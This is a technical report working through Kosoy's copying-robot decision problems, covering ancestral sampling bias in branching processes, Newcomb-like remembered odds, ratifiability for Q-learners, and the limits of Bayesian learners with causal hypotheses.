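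If a robot in state s has successors in several states, each successor will appear in the memories of later robots in proportion to its number of descendants. This gives Kosoy's formula for the subjective transition probability, the frequency with which a transition appears in the history of the average robot at a late time:

P(s → t) = E(t | s) × η(t) ÷ Σᵤ E(u | s) × η(u)

Here E(t | s) is the expected number of successors in state t, and the sum runs over all states u. A robot in s0 always moves to s1. For a robot in s1, the formula gives

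P(s1 → s0) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1.618) = 0.382

P(s1 → s1) = 1.618 ÷ (1 + 1.618) = 0.618

These are the odds of an ordinary Markov chain, and a robot can learn them. The conflict between steps 2 and 3 remains, but it doesn't affect most of a long memory. Of the robots that were in s1 one step ago, exactly half are in s1 now, because the two kinds of successor haven't had time to multiply. Of those that were in s1 two steps ago, 2/3 went to s1 next. For three steps ago the share is 3/5, and earlier visits follow the sequence in the first table. Only the last few transitions in a memory have probabilities noticeably different from 0.618, so they barely change the frequencies a robot counts over a thousand steps.

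### What is known about ancestors

The family tree of these robots is a branching process, a model in which individuals reproduce at random and independently of one another. Hahn and colleagues trace the simplest version to 1845, when it was used to explain why some aristocratic surnames died out. They trace the version with several types of individual to work by Kolmogorov and Sevast'yanov in the 1940s. The bias that Kosoy describes is familiar in biology. Cheek and Johnston point out that all your ancestors had children, although many people have none, and that Genghis Khan is more likely to be your ancestor than a particular medieval monk is.

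Georgii and Baake's *Supercritical multitype branching processes* studies such ancestors when there are finitely many types and every type can eventually produce every other. Each individual lives for a random time and is then replaced by a random collection of offspring. The results cover the supercritical case, in which the expected population grows exponentially, and hold with probability one if the population never dies out.

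If we draw an individual at a late time, the probability that its distant ancestor had a given type is proportional to that type's share of the population multiplied by the type's long-run fertility, which is the same quantity as η. In the two-state chain, the long-run shares are 0.382 for s0 and 0.618 for s1. Multiplying these by 1 and 1.618 and rescaling gives 0.276 and 0.724. So at a late time about 38 percent of the robots are in s0, but s0 takes up only about 28 percent of what they remember, because robots that were in s0 long ago have fewer descendants than those that were in s1.

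A stronger theorem covers whole histories. Georgii and Baake define a Markov chain called the retrospective mutation chain. Its probabilities of moving from one type to another weight the expected offspring by their fertility, as Kosoy's formula does. They prove that the pattern of types in an individual's ancestry comes close to this chain for all but a vanishing fraction of the population. Kosoy needed this kind of guarantee for her robots because it describes almost every individual, not just an average over all of them. Georgii and Baake also estimate how fast individuals with unusual histories become rare.

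Their model uses continuous time, whereas Kosoy's robots all move in step. If each robot in her example instead waited a random time, one minute on average, before its successors replaced it, the probabilities of going from s1 to s0 or back to s1 would still be 0.382 and 0.618. But the remembered waits would average only 0.618 minutes, because robots that reproduced early have more descendants.

Kosoy's formula and the theorem both use expected numbers of successors, which can be misleading in a small population. Suppose the robot that becomes ten whenever it observes c is the only robot. After one step, there is a 90 percent chance of a single robot that doesn't remember c and a 10 percent chance of ten robots that do. A robot drawn at random from the resulting population remembers c with probability 10 percent, which matches the physical probability, rather than the 53 percent that expected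 numbers give. The same is true of the lone lottery gambler, for whom self-sampling gives the ticket's ordinary odds.

Cheek and Johnston show how the bias appears as the population grows. If n cells are alive when one of them is replaced by k, such an event lies on the ancestry of a randomly drawn later cell at

n × k ÷ (n + k − 1)

times its ordinary rate. When k is 10, the factor is 1 for a single cell, 5.3 for ten cells and 9.9 for a thousand. A growing population therefore leaves its members with a memory in which the early stretch is less biased than the rest, even though the laws of reproduction never changed.

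Cheek and Johnston suspect that the ancestral bias has already misled biologists. Studies that reconstructed the human embryo's first divisions by sequencing DNA from adult cells inferred that cells mutated more per division at the very beginning than later. A model with constant rates of division and mutation predicts a similar pattern once the bias is included, although the agreement is only qualitative. For robots that keep learning in a growing population, the early period becomes a negligible part of memory, and the odds they get by counting approach those in Kosoy's formula.

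Her correction covers only chains without choices. When robots have several actions, any fixed rule for choosing an action in each state turns the AMDP into a chain with its own table of successors and eigenvector. Changing the rule can change how many descendants each state leaves. This can change the remembered odds of a transition even if its physical odds stay the same, as in Kosoy's example with a fair toss and two copying actions.

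## A coin toss whose remembered odds depend on later copying

Kosoy's example has two states, s0 and s1, and three actions. Action c is a fair coin toss that leaves one robot, in s0 or s1 with probability 1/2 each, whatever state the robot started in. Action a turns a robot in s0 into two robots in s0 and has no effect on a robot in s1. Action b turns a robot in s1 into two robots in s1 and has no effect on a robot in s0.

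Two populations, each starting with 100 robots, alternate tossing and copying. One performs c, a, c, a and so on, and the other performs c, b, c, b and so on. We assume the tosses come out exactly even.

| | After c: in s0 / in s1 | After copying: in s0 / in s1 | Share that remembers s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, then a | 50 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 2/3 |
| c, then b | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 1/3 |

The odds of the next toss don't depend on the state, so the 150 robots in the first population split 75 and 75, and action a turns them into 225. The robots that remember s0 from the first toss now multiply at the same rate as those that remember s1, so 150 of the 225 remember s0, which is still 2/3. This share stops changing once the robots have done the copying that follows the first toss, whereas in the two-state chain it changed at every step.

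The eigenvector formula gives the same answer. It needs a chain in which the state determines what happens next, so the state has to include whether a robot is about to toss or about to copy. For the population that uses a, let u be the η of a robot about to toss, and let v₀ and v₁ be the η of a robot about to copy in s0 and in s1. Then

λ × v₀ = 2u

λ × v₁ = u

λ × u = ½v₀ + ½v₁

The first two lines give v₀ = 2v₁, so the subjective transition probability from c to s0 is ½v₀ ÷ (½v₀ + ½v₁) = 2/3. In the population that uses b, v₁ = 2v₀, so this probability is 1/3.

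Both policies begin with c and differ only afterwards, so in a causal environment the first toss would have the same probabilities under both. But the average robot remembers s0 from that toss with probability 2/3 under one policy and 1/3 under the other, which no single causal environment can produce. Kosoy concludes that an AMDP with choices generally cannot be described as an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, even if it has finitely many states, and that copying effectively produces a Newcomb-like environment.

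### Copying as a fallible predictor

Kosoy works out only these two policies. The figures below for other policies, other numbers of copies and rewards follow from her rules by arithmetic, but she does not give them.

Suppose the robots choose a with probability p and b otherwise, without regard to their state. A robot in s0 then has 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p successors on average, and a robot in s1 has p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The remembered odds of s0 are

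(1 + p) ÷ [(1 + p) + (2 − p)] = (1 + p)/3,

which rises from 1/3 for robots that never choose a to 2/3 for robots that always do.

It is also worth sorting the memories by what the robot did after the toss. If p is 1/2, 100 robots split into four groups of 25, and copying doubles two of the groups:

| | Chose a | Chose b |
|---|---|---|
| c landed in s0 | 25 become 50 | 25 stay 25 |
| c landed in s1 | 25 stay 25 | 25 become 50 |

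Of the 75 robots that remember choosing a, 50 remember s0, compared with 25 of the 75 that remember choosing b. These shares, 2/3 and 1/3, are the same for every p between 0 and 1, because changing p scales both groups in a column by the same factor. If a and b produced m robots instead of two, the shares would be m/(m + 1) and 1/(m + 1).

If s0 means that the box is full and a means taking one box, the average robot remembers a full box in 2/3 of the cases in which it took one box and an empty box in 2/3 of the cases in which it took both. This is what it would remember if a predictor with an accuracy of 2/3 had decided whether to fill the box. With four copies the accuracy is 80 percent, with nine it is 90 percent, and with 99 it is 99 percent.

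*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) writes Newcomb's problem with an 80 percent predictor as a short probabilistic program. The program draws the prediction and the choice separately, each by a fair coin, then keeps a matching pair with probability 4/5 and a non-matching pair with probability 1/5. With $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, taking one box averages $8 among the pairs it keeps, and taking both averages $3. Kosoy's robots with m = 4 go through the same steps, except that they multiply the matching pairs by four instead of keeping them four times as often as non-matching ones, which gives the same proportions.

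The accuracy has a different source, however. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses how a predictor that examines each participant beforehand could achieve significant accuracy in realistic scenarios. Its author thinks it is clear that one should take both boxes in those scenarios. Nobody examines the robots, and the match between state and choice would be just as good if a robot chose between a and b by a second fair toss that no one could foresee. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces policy-dependent environments to other agents, predictors, markets, users or institutions that form expectations about an agent and respond to them. The robots' environment depends on policy even though it contains nothing that forms expectations.

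The comparison with a predictor of fixed accuracy holds only while the robots ignore their state. They can instead choose based on it, because they see how the toss landed before they choose. If they choose a in s0 and b in s1, every remembered a goes with s0 and every remembered b with s1. The predictor then looks infallible, but the odds of s0 are only 1/2, since every robot doubles.

### A bonus for the other action

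To turn the example into a decision problem, give a robot a reward of 1 whenever c lands in s0 and a bonus of 0.1 whenever it chooses b. Every successor inherits the memory of these rewards. The possible outcomes of one cycle, a toss followed by a choice, can then be set out like the boxes in Newcomb's problem:

| | c landed in s0 | c landed in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a | reward 1, two successors | reward 0, one successor |
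| Choose b | reward 1.1, one successor | reward 0.1, two successors |

In both columns, b gives 0.1 more reward. Choosing b doesn't cancel the reward for s0 or affect the next toss, so the robot loses nothing by choosing it.

Leaving aside policies that also use the memory of earlier tosses, and those that randomise, there are four ways to choose:

| Policy | Successors after s0 / after s1 | Remembered odds of s0 | Average robot's reward per cycle |
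|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 / 1 | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| a in s0, b in s1 | 2 / 2 | 1/2 | 0.550 |
| b in s0, a in s1 | 1 / 1 | 1/2 | 0.550 |
| Always b | 1 / 2 | 1/3 | 0.433 |

To check the last row, we again start with 100 robots. The 50 that landed in s0 stay 50 and have 1.1 each, while the 50 that landed in s1 become 100 and have 0.1 each. The total is 65 across 150 robots, an average of 0.433. So b is the better action for every robot in every state, but it gives the worst average when all the robots take it. Always choosing a gives the best average but is not ratifiable, because each robot that follows this policy could do better by choosing b.

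If the bonus is r, always a still earns 2/3 and always b earns 1/3 + r, so they are level when r is 1/3. The two mixed policies earn 1/2 + r/2, which is also 2/3 at that point. With m copies the break-even bonus is (m − 1)/(m + 1), or 0.8 for nine copies. The same rule holds for Newcomb's problem. Taking only the opaque box earns more if the content of the transparent box, as a fraction of the prize, is less than twice the predictor's accuracy minus 1. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 that fraction is 0.001, which gives the threshold of 50.05 percent.

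It is less obvious who is worse off when a robot chooses b. If all 100 robots intend to choose a but one of those in s0 chooses b instead, the population ends up with 149 robots and a total reward of 99.1, instead of 150 robots and a total of 100. The average falls from 0.6667 to 0.6651, although no robot has less than it would have had. The robot that switched has 0.1 more, and the only other change is that one robot that would have remembered a win does not exist. If the switch happens in s1, the average falls because one more robot remembers a loss.

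The robots differ from people in Newcomb's problem. A man who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 can wish he were the kind of person who takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A robot in s1 would have landed there under any policy, so it can wish only that more of its fellow robots had landed in s0. The case for always a therefore depends on choosing to maximise the average robot's reward. If we instead add up the rewards that all living robots remember after one cycle, starting from 100 robots, always a gives 100 and doubling in both states gives 110. Kosoy's "selfish" score is an average, so producing more robots does not in itself raise it.

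### Choosing after the boxes are open

In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot see into the opaque box, whereas Kosoy's robots observe their state before they copy. Their situation corresponds to the version described in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million if and only if they predicted that the agent would take one box upon seeing it.

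This changes what some theorists recommend. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) compares three agents in the transparent problem. Carl reasons causally and Eve reasons from evidence. Both take two boxes, and because the predictor knew they would, they end up with little money. Eve would have taken one box in the original problem, because doing so was evidence that the box was full. Once she can see the money, she learns nothing more about it from her choice. Fiona treats her decision as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. She takes only one box, and because the predictor foresaw this, she finds both full.

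The robots are in Eve's position. If they had to choose between a and b before seeing the result of the toss, an evidential theorist who reasoned as the average robot would compare 2/3 for a with 1/3 + 0.1 for b and choose a. A robot that sees s0 has no such reason to choose a, because it is certain to get 1.1 from b and 1 from a. The only remaining argument for a is the argument for choosing a whole policy in advance and sticking to it.

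Sticking to this policy is harder than in the transparent problem. There, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, the prediction depends only on what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full. An agent therefore loses nothing by planning to take both boxes whenever the second one is empty. A robot that did the equivalent, choosing a in s0 and b in s1, would lower the remembered odds of s0 from 2/3 to 1/2. An agent like Fiona also never sees an empty box if the predictor is perfect, whereas half of the robots see s1 after every toss, whatever their policy. Each of those robots has to give up the 0.1 after already losing the toss to keep the average at 0.667.

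*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* makes different kinds of agent compete on the transparent problem, with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time and rewards of 10,000 and 1,000. Kosoy's robots all run the same program, and her result would not hold if different programs competed in this way. Robots that choose a in s0 and b in s1 double in number every cycle, whereas robots that always choose a increase by half. If the two groups start out equal in size, the first outnumbers the second by about 18 to 1 after ten cycles. A robot drawn from the mixed population would then most probably belong to the first group, even though robots that always choose a remember more reward.

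### When one counts, and from how many robots

Immediately after a toss, half of the robots are in s0 under every policy. The figure of 2/3 appears only one step later, after a round of copying. Biologists find the same gap when they trace ancestry. *Optimal control and the dynamics of ancestral lineages*, a paper in population genetics, traces a sampled individual's line backwards and calculates the probable genotype of each ancestor. At the moment of sampling, the ancestor is the individual itself, so the ancestral frequencies equal those in the population. The two sets of frequencies differ only further back, where the ancestors have had time to leave more or fewer descendants.

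So a robot that has learned the odds from a long memory and says "two chances in three" before the next toss is making a poor forecast of what it will see next. Suppose each robot buys a ticket before the toss that pays 1 if the fair coin c lands in s0. If the ticket pays out at once, 50 of the 100 buyers collect and the fair price is 1/2. Suppose instead that it pays out after the copying, and every successor inherits both the ticket and the cost of buying it. If the robots use a, 100 of 150 collect and the fair price is 2/3. If they use b, the fair price is 1/3.

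The commenter who had questioned the two-state chain found this example unclear for a related reason. If robots know their histories, no robot at the step in question should assign the probability 2/3, because the physical odds are even before the toss and every robot knows the result after it. Kosoy had answered an earlier form of this worry by pointing out that the probabilities describe whole histories, as they do when theorists prove regret bounds for ordinary learners. The commenter withdrew the objection once he saw that he had been thinking of the wrong kind of reward, since a score based on the reward in the average robot's memory depends on the remembered odds.

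He had also suggested a simpler illustration, in which an agent gambles until it wins and then copies itself. If the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000 per gamble and winners double at every step from then on, a robot that wins on its first gamble has twice as many descendants at a late time as one that wins on its second, and four times as many as one that wins on its third. In a large enough crowd, nearly all the late robots are descended from early winners, and 50.05 percent of them remember winning on the first attempt. If the winners never copied themselves, the figure would be 0.1 percent.

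The number of robots at the start matters for the coin toss too. Suppose we start with one robot that always chooses a. Every later robot remembers the same result of the first toss, whether s0 or s1, so copying cannot change the proportion that remember s0. A robot drawn at random from the resulting population therefore remembers s0 from the first toss with probability 1/2, however late we draw it.

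Weighting by expected numbers instead gives a probability of 2/3 for remembering s0, because on average ½ × 2 = 1 robot remembers s0 and ½ × 1 = 0.5 remember s1. As with the lone lottery gambler, this is the right figure for a robot drawn from the pooled populations of many separate worlds, but not for one drawn within a single world.

The disagreement shrinks as more robots toss at once:

| Robots that toss | Chance that a robot drawn afterwards remembers s0 |
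|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.665 |
| No limit | 0.667 |

With two robots, for example, both land in s0 a quarter of the time, and then every robot remembers s0. Half the time they land in different states, and then two of the three resulting robots remember s0. The expected fraction of robots that remember s0 is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.583.

A population that starts from one founder moves down this table as it grows. The average robot's chance of remembering s0 is 0.500 for the first toss, 0.542 for the second and 0.575 for the third. With the bonus of 0.1, always b earns more in the first two cycles, 0.600 against 0.500 and then 0.558 against 0.542. Always a earns more in the third, 0.575 against 0.525. Kosoy discounts later rewards, so always b earns more overall if the discount factor is low enough. Her claims, however, concern a discount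 factor close to 1 and an older population.

Georgii and Baake include a classical theorem about populations that survive and keep growing. The proportions of the different types in such a population settle at the same values in every run. The population's size divided by its expected growth also settles, but at a number that varies from run to run. A founder that lands in s0 a few times in a row early on will permanently have more descendants than one that doesn't, but over a long enough history the descendants of both will remember close to two thirds of their tosses as s0.

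### The view from outside

None of this requires influencing the past. Imagine an experimenter who photographs 100 robots just after the toss, 50 in each state, and only then tells them whether to use a or b. The instruction can't change the photograph, but it determines whether the robots in s0 or those in s1 each get a second successor, and so whether 100 or 50 of the 150 robots alive a moment later remember s0. Adam's deck of cards was also in order before Eve made her plan, but the robots' odds, unlike Adam's, come from counting robots.

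Biologists do roughly this with bacteria. Nozoe, Kussell and Wakamoto (2017), in *Inferring fitness landscapes and selection on phenotypic states from single-cell genealogical data*, analysed time-lapse images of growing *E. coli* that show every division, and so the complete family tree. They use two probabilities for a line of descent, which match the two ways of picking a line in the two-state chain. The chronological probability is the chance of picking the line by following the tree forwards and tossing a coin at every division, and the retrospective probability is the chance of picking it by choosing a final cell at random and tracing back. In a tree that ends with 13 cells, every line has a retrospective probability of 1/13, but its chronological probability is 1/8 if it has three divisions and 1/32 if it has five.

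The two probabilities agree if every line has divided the same number of times. Both mixed policies leave the robots with the true odds of the coin because every robot doubles after every toss under one policy and none does under the other.

Given the whole tree, one can also calculate how many successors each state produces. Nozoe and colleagues measure how strongly a trait correlates with reproduction by multiplying the population's growth factor by the ratio of the trait's retrospective probability to its chronological probability, then taking the logarithm and dividing by the time elapsed. For robots that always choose a, the population grows by a factor of 1.5 per cycle, so the product is 1.5 × (2/3 ÷ 1/2) = 2 for s0 and 1.5 × (1/3 ÷ 1/2) = 1 for s1. These are the numbers of successors in Kosoy's rules. Nozoe and colleagues warn that their measure establishes a correlation with reproduction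 and not its cause, but the cause is known in Kosoy's example because she wrote the rules.

They use the two probabilities to find out whether a population grows differently under an antibiotic because individual cells respond to the drug or because some kinds of cell now leave more descendants than others. The same bookkeeping works for the robots' rewards when all of them switch from always a to always b:

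| | Always a | Always b | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per cycle along a chronological line | 0.500 | 0.600 | +0.100 |
| Reward per cycle in the average robot's memory | 0.667 | 0.433 | −0.233 |
| Difference, due to copying | +0.167 | −0.167 | −0.333 |

A causal theorist would count the first row, where "always b" leads by exactly the bonus. The last row shows how the policy affects who is there to remember. That row changes by one third, which equals the break-even bonus given earlier.

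An experimenter who has the full tree can fill in every row, but a robot remembers only one path through the tree, in effect sampled by the retrospective method. If the robot has always chosen a, it can't tell from its record of tosses whether the coin is fair and followed by copying, or lands in s0 two times out of three.

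## What value-based and Bayesian learners do

A robot that can't tell which account of the coin is true still has to choose its next action, and how well it does depends on how its program uses memories to make that choice. Some programs keep a running estimate of each action's value. Bayesian programs instead weigh hypotheses about the world against one another.

### Estimating the value of each action

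Bell and colleagues study programs that estimate values, and they do so in what they call a Newcomblike decision process. This is a Markov decision process with one change. The functions that give the next state (T) and the reward (R) take the agent's policy π as an input:

ordinary process: T(s, a), R(s, a, s′)

Newcomblike process: T(s, a, π), R(s, a, s′, π)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The functions are defined even for actions the policy never takes, so two-boxing has a definite reward for an agent whose policy is to one-box.

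The Q-value q(a | s) under a policy π is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s, given that the agent's policy is π and that it follows π afterwards. A value-based learner doesn't know this number. It keeps an estimate Q(a | s) in a table and corrects the estimate after each step. The method called Q-learning uses the rule

new Q(a | s) = (1 − α) × old Q(a | s) + α × (r + γ × highest Q in the next state)

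where r is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor and α sets how fast the estimate moves. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it has to try the others sometimes. An ε-greedy learner does this with a small probability ε. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for actions that have higher estimates, and a "temperature" controls how much more. As the temperature falls, the learner concentrates on the action that looks best.

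In the version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, where the predictor knows the policy, a learner that takes one box with probability p faces these values:

| p | Value of one-boxing (10p) | Value of two-boxing (5 + 10p) | Average reward (5 + 5p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The learner compares the two middle columns, where two-boxing is always worth 5 more, so it two-boxes more often. That lowers p, and both values fall. The learner keeps no estimate of the average reward in the last column, so the drop from 9.5 to 5 doesn't make it two-box less often.

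### Where these learners can settle

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues generalises this. It assumes that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes an action whose estimated value is the highest or nearly so. It also assumes that if the learner's policy converges, its estimates converge to the true Q-values under that policy. Then any policy the learner converges to must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest Q-value when the agent follows that policy. The proof is that if some other action were better, its estimate would eventually be higher, and the learner would move away from the policy.

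Q-learning and two related methods satisfy the second assumption if the learner keeps trying every action, its learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to the policy, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the odds only slightly. Bell and colleagues consider continuity realistic because a predictor that cannot work out exact probabilities from an agent's code can still estimate them by running the code many times. Continuity also guarantees that at least one ratifiable policy exists.

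In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which is the worst policy available. Other problems have several ratifiable policies of different quality. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent that draws its actions from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A a third of the time are all ratifiable, with average rewards of 2, 1 and 2/3. A learner that starts by mostly playing B will find that B earns more and can keep playing it.

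The theorem constrains a learner less if it stops exploring, because the learner may never find out that an untried action is better. The theorem then requires only that all the actions the learner still takes be equally good, and a policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically. A learner that stopped trying two-boxing early could therefore keep one-boxing, but only because its information is poor.

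### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, published by Gibbard and Harper in 1976, Death can predict a man's policy and has already gone to the city where he expects to find the man. The man may stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death is in the other city. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and let Death choose each city with the same probability as the man does. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. But an ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one action, so it can never settle on an even mixture. It mostly flees to Aleppo until its estimate for Aleppo falls below its estimate for Damascus, then mostly stays in Damascus until the reverse happens. It may well choose each city half the time in the long run,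 but Death's choice depends on the learner's current policy. If ε gives the less favoured city a probability of 1 percent, the expected reward is 2 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2.

Continuity matters here too, because no policy would be ratifiable if Death always went to the city the man was more likely to choose, and to Damascus in a tie. The man would always do better in the city Death had not chosen.

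A softmax learner can choose two actions with equal probability, and in simulations it often finds the right mixture. Bell and colleagues changed the problem so that meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. If the learner flees to Aleppo with probability q, the expected payoff is 10 − 5q in Aleppo and 10q in Damascus. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is both the ratifiable policy and the best one. In 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each of many cooling speeds, the learner reliably reached this mixture if its temperature fell slowly enough.

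Slow cooling does not always help. In the Repellor Problem, which Bell and colleagues designed to make softmax learners fail, the only ratifiable policy takes each of three actions with equal probability. Near that policy, the action the learner already takes most has the highest expected reward. For probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, their formula gives expected rewards of about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so a learner that moves slightly away from equal probabilities moves further away. They prove that such a learner almost surely never converges to any policy.

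They also suspect, but have not proved, that learners fail to converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the reward is 1 for a win and −10 for a loss, and the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching moves, at longer and longer intervals.

### Robots that learn to choose b

Value-based learners have no such trouble converging in Kosoy's three-action example. With the bonus, b is worth 0.1 more than a in both states, under every policy. "Always b" is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and the learners drift to it, so the average robot gets 0.433 per cycle instead of 0.667.

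Bell and colleagues prove their theorem for one agent and do not consider copying. Here, each robot learns from its own line of descent, and some lines grow faster than others. This difference doesn't matter in this example, though it could in others. Every robot that has tried both actions in a state has the same gap of 0.1 between them in its table. Robots that happen to choose a in s0 and b in s1 multiply fastest for a while, but they have the same gap in their tables, so they also move towards b.

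Whether these robots have lost anything depends on what one compares them with. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025), a work in economic theory, warns about the usual measure of regret, called external regret. It compares a learner's reward with what a fixed alternative would have earned from the same sequence of events. The comparison is meaningful only if the alternative would have left those events unchanged. Policy regret instead uses the events that would have followed from the alternative policy. For the robots, the two measures rank the policies in opposite order:

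| | Always a | Always b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per cycle | 0.667 | 0.433 |
| Best fixed action, with the remembered tosses unchanged | 0.767 | 0.433 |
| Best fixed action, with the tosses its own users remember | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| External regret | 0.100 | 0 |
| Policy regret | 0 | 0.233 |

A learner that drives its external regret to zero ends up at b. Policy regret is the measure that fits Kosoy's score, but it is harder to control. *Robust Learning with Private Information* notes that useful guarantees generally require limits on how the other side can respond, for instance that it reacts only to the last few rounds.

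### What a Bayesian learner can learn

A Bayesian learner does not have to compare actions one at a time. It can work out what each hypothesis implies for a whole policy. Its performance is easiest to judge in a causal environment μ, where the odds depend only on the past. Let V(π, μ) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in μ, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it stays between 0 and 1 when each reward does. The regret of π is

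regret(π, μ) = V(best policy for μ, μ) − V(π, μ)

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. These policies can include exploration, because the share of total reward lost to a fixed amount of it also goes to zero.

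Some classes of environments are not learnable because mistakes are permanent. In an example the primer takes from Marcus Hutter, an agent that first goes left spends eternity in heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step, and one that first goes right spends it in hell, with a reward of 0. A second environment reverses the directions. An agent that goes left with probability x has a regret of 1 − x in the first environment and x in the second. The two regrets add up to 1, so no policy can make both vanish. The primer calls a state like hell a trap.

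A Bayesian learner follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The primer proves that this learner learns any learnable countable class of environments, as long as its prior gives every environment in the class a nonzero probability. Bayesian learning is therefore as good as any other method at telling apart the environments it considers possible.

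The class of environments can be very large. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) allow each observation to depend on the entire history in any way. An environment is forgiving enough for their result if an agent that acts badly for k steps, and then learns which environment it is in, can catch up with one that acted well from the beginning, apart from a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. For any countable class of such environments, they construct a policy that eventually earns the best possible average reward in each.

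The robots' world is forgiving in this sense. Robots that have wasted a thousand cycles on b can still switch to a, and late robots will remember s0 in two thirds of the tosses made after the switch, so traps cannot explain a failure to learn here. The difficulty is that these theorems cover only causal environments.

A causal environment gives the first toss only one probability, so it can't match both the 2/3 and the 1/3 that the two populations remember. The best compromise, 1/2, is off by 1/6 for each population. Spreading probability over many hypotheses doesn't help, because a weighted mixture of causal environments is itself a causal environment, as the primer explains.

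### Can a false hypothesis be good enough?

It doesn't follow that a Bayesian must choose badly. Kosoy says only that Bayesian agents "most probably" cannot learn such worlds, and gives no proof. The test below is this report's own reasoning from her copying rules, not a published result.

After the first toss, a causal hypothesis can make the odds depend on earlier choices, and by the hundredth toss there are 99 of them. One such hypothesis is that the previous copying action influences the next toss, so that c lands in s0 with probability 2/3 after an a and 1/3 after a b. This is false, but it matches what the robots remember. Those that always choose a remember s0 two thirds of the time, and those that always choose b remember it one third of the time. The hypothesis also leads to the right decision. If it were true, choosing a would give up a bonus of 0.1 now and add 1/3 to the expected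 reward from the next toss. This is worthwhile for any discount factor above 0.3, so a robot that believed the hypothesis and had such a discount factor would always choose a and earn 0.667.

The hypothesis survives because these robots never vary their habits. Suppose instead that they choose between a and b by tossing a second fair coin. The average robot then remembers s0 with these frequencies:

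| | Toss followed by a | Toss followed by b | All tosses | Frequency the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous copying action was a | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Previous copying action was b | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The remembered toss depends only on the following action, not the previous one. After 100 tosses, the rival hypothesis that c is a fair coin typically fits about 360 times better, since it assigns each pair of one s0 and one s1 a probability of 1/4 rather than 2/9, and (9/8)⁵⁰ ≈ 360. The coin is in fact physically fair. But if copying cannot influence it, the best plan is to collect the bonus, so the robots switch to b. The coin then seems to land in s0 only a third of the time. To a robot that considers only causal hypotheses, this looks like bad luck or a change in the coin.

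Instead of varying the action at random in every cycle, robots that normally use a could experiment by deciding in advance to use b for L cycles in a row. One rival to the false hypothesis is that c always lands in s0 two thirds of the time, whatever the robots do. On L − 1 of the tosses in the trial, the previous and following actions are both b. These tosses land in s0 a third of the time, which favours the false hypothesis. The first toss after the trial comes after a b but before an a. It lands in s0 two thirds of the time, which on average favours the rival as much as each of those L − 1 tosses favours the false hypothesis. A trial of one cycle is therefore evidence against the false hypothesis, a trial of two cycles is neutral, and a longer trial supports it.

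So a Bayesian robot that experiments in long stretches may keep the false hypothesis and do well, depending on what else it considers possible. One alternative is that the coin happened to change during exactly those L tosses for reasons unrelated to the robots. This hypothesis predicts every toss at least as well as the false one does, and it leads to b. A broad prior contains many hypotheses of this kind, and whether they become more probable than the false one depends on how much probability each had at the start.

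For any single policy, some causal environment predicts what robots following that policy remember in the long run. Tabulating how often each observation immediately follows each history gives such an environment. Bayesian robots can therefore become good at predicting their own memories, but they have no reliable way to tell what they would remember under a policy they are not following.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) introduced a concept from economics that applies to such a learner. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit, among those it considers possible, to the data that its strategy produces. If the robots consider both the false hypothesis and constant biases of the coin, their example has at least two such equilibria. They can always choose a and believe that the previous action influences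 the toss, or always choose b and believe that the coin lands in s0 a third of the time. Both beliefs fit the robots' memories perfectly. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that, under certain conditions on the agent and on how well its data distinguish its hypotheses, if the frequencies of its actions settle, they settle at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which rules out neither of the robots' two equilibria.

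Kosoy's "most probably" therefore seems reasonable for a learner that gives real weight to many causal worlds, experiments freely and has to do well in whichever copying world it is in, but it is too strong for a learner with a narrow prior that happens to suit the example. A proof would have to rule out every prior, including those whose false hypotheses lead to good decisions by accident.

### Giving credit to whole cycles

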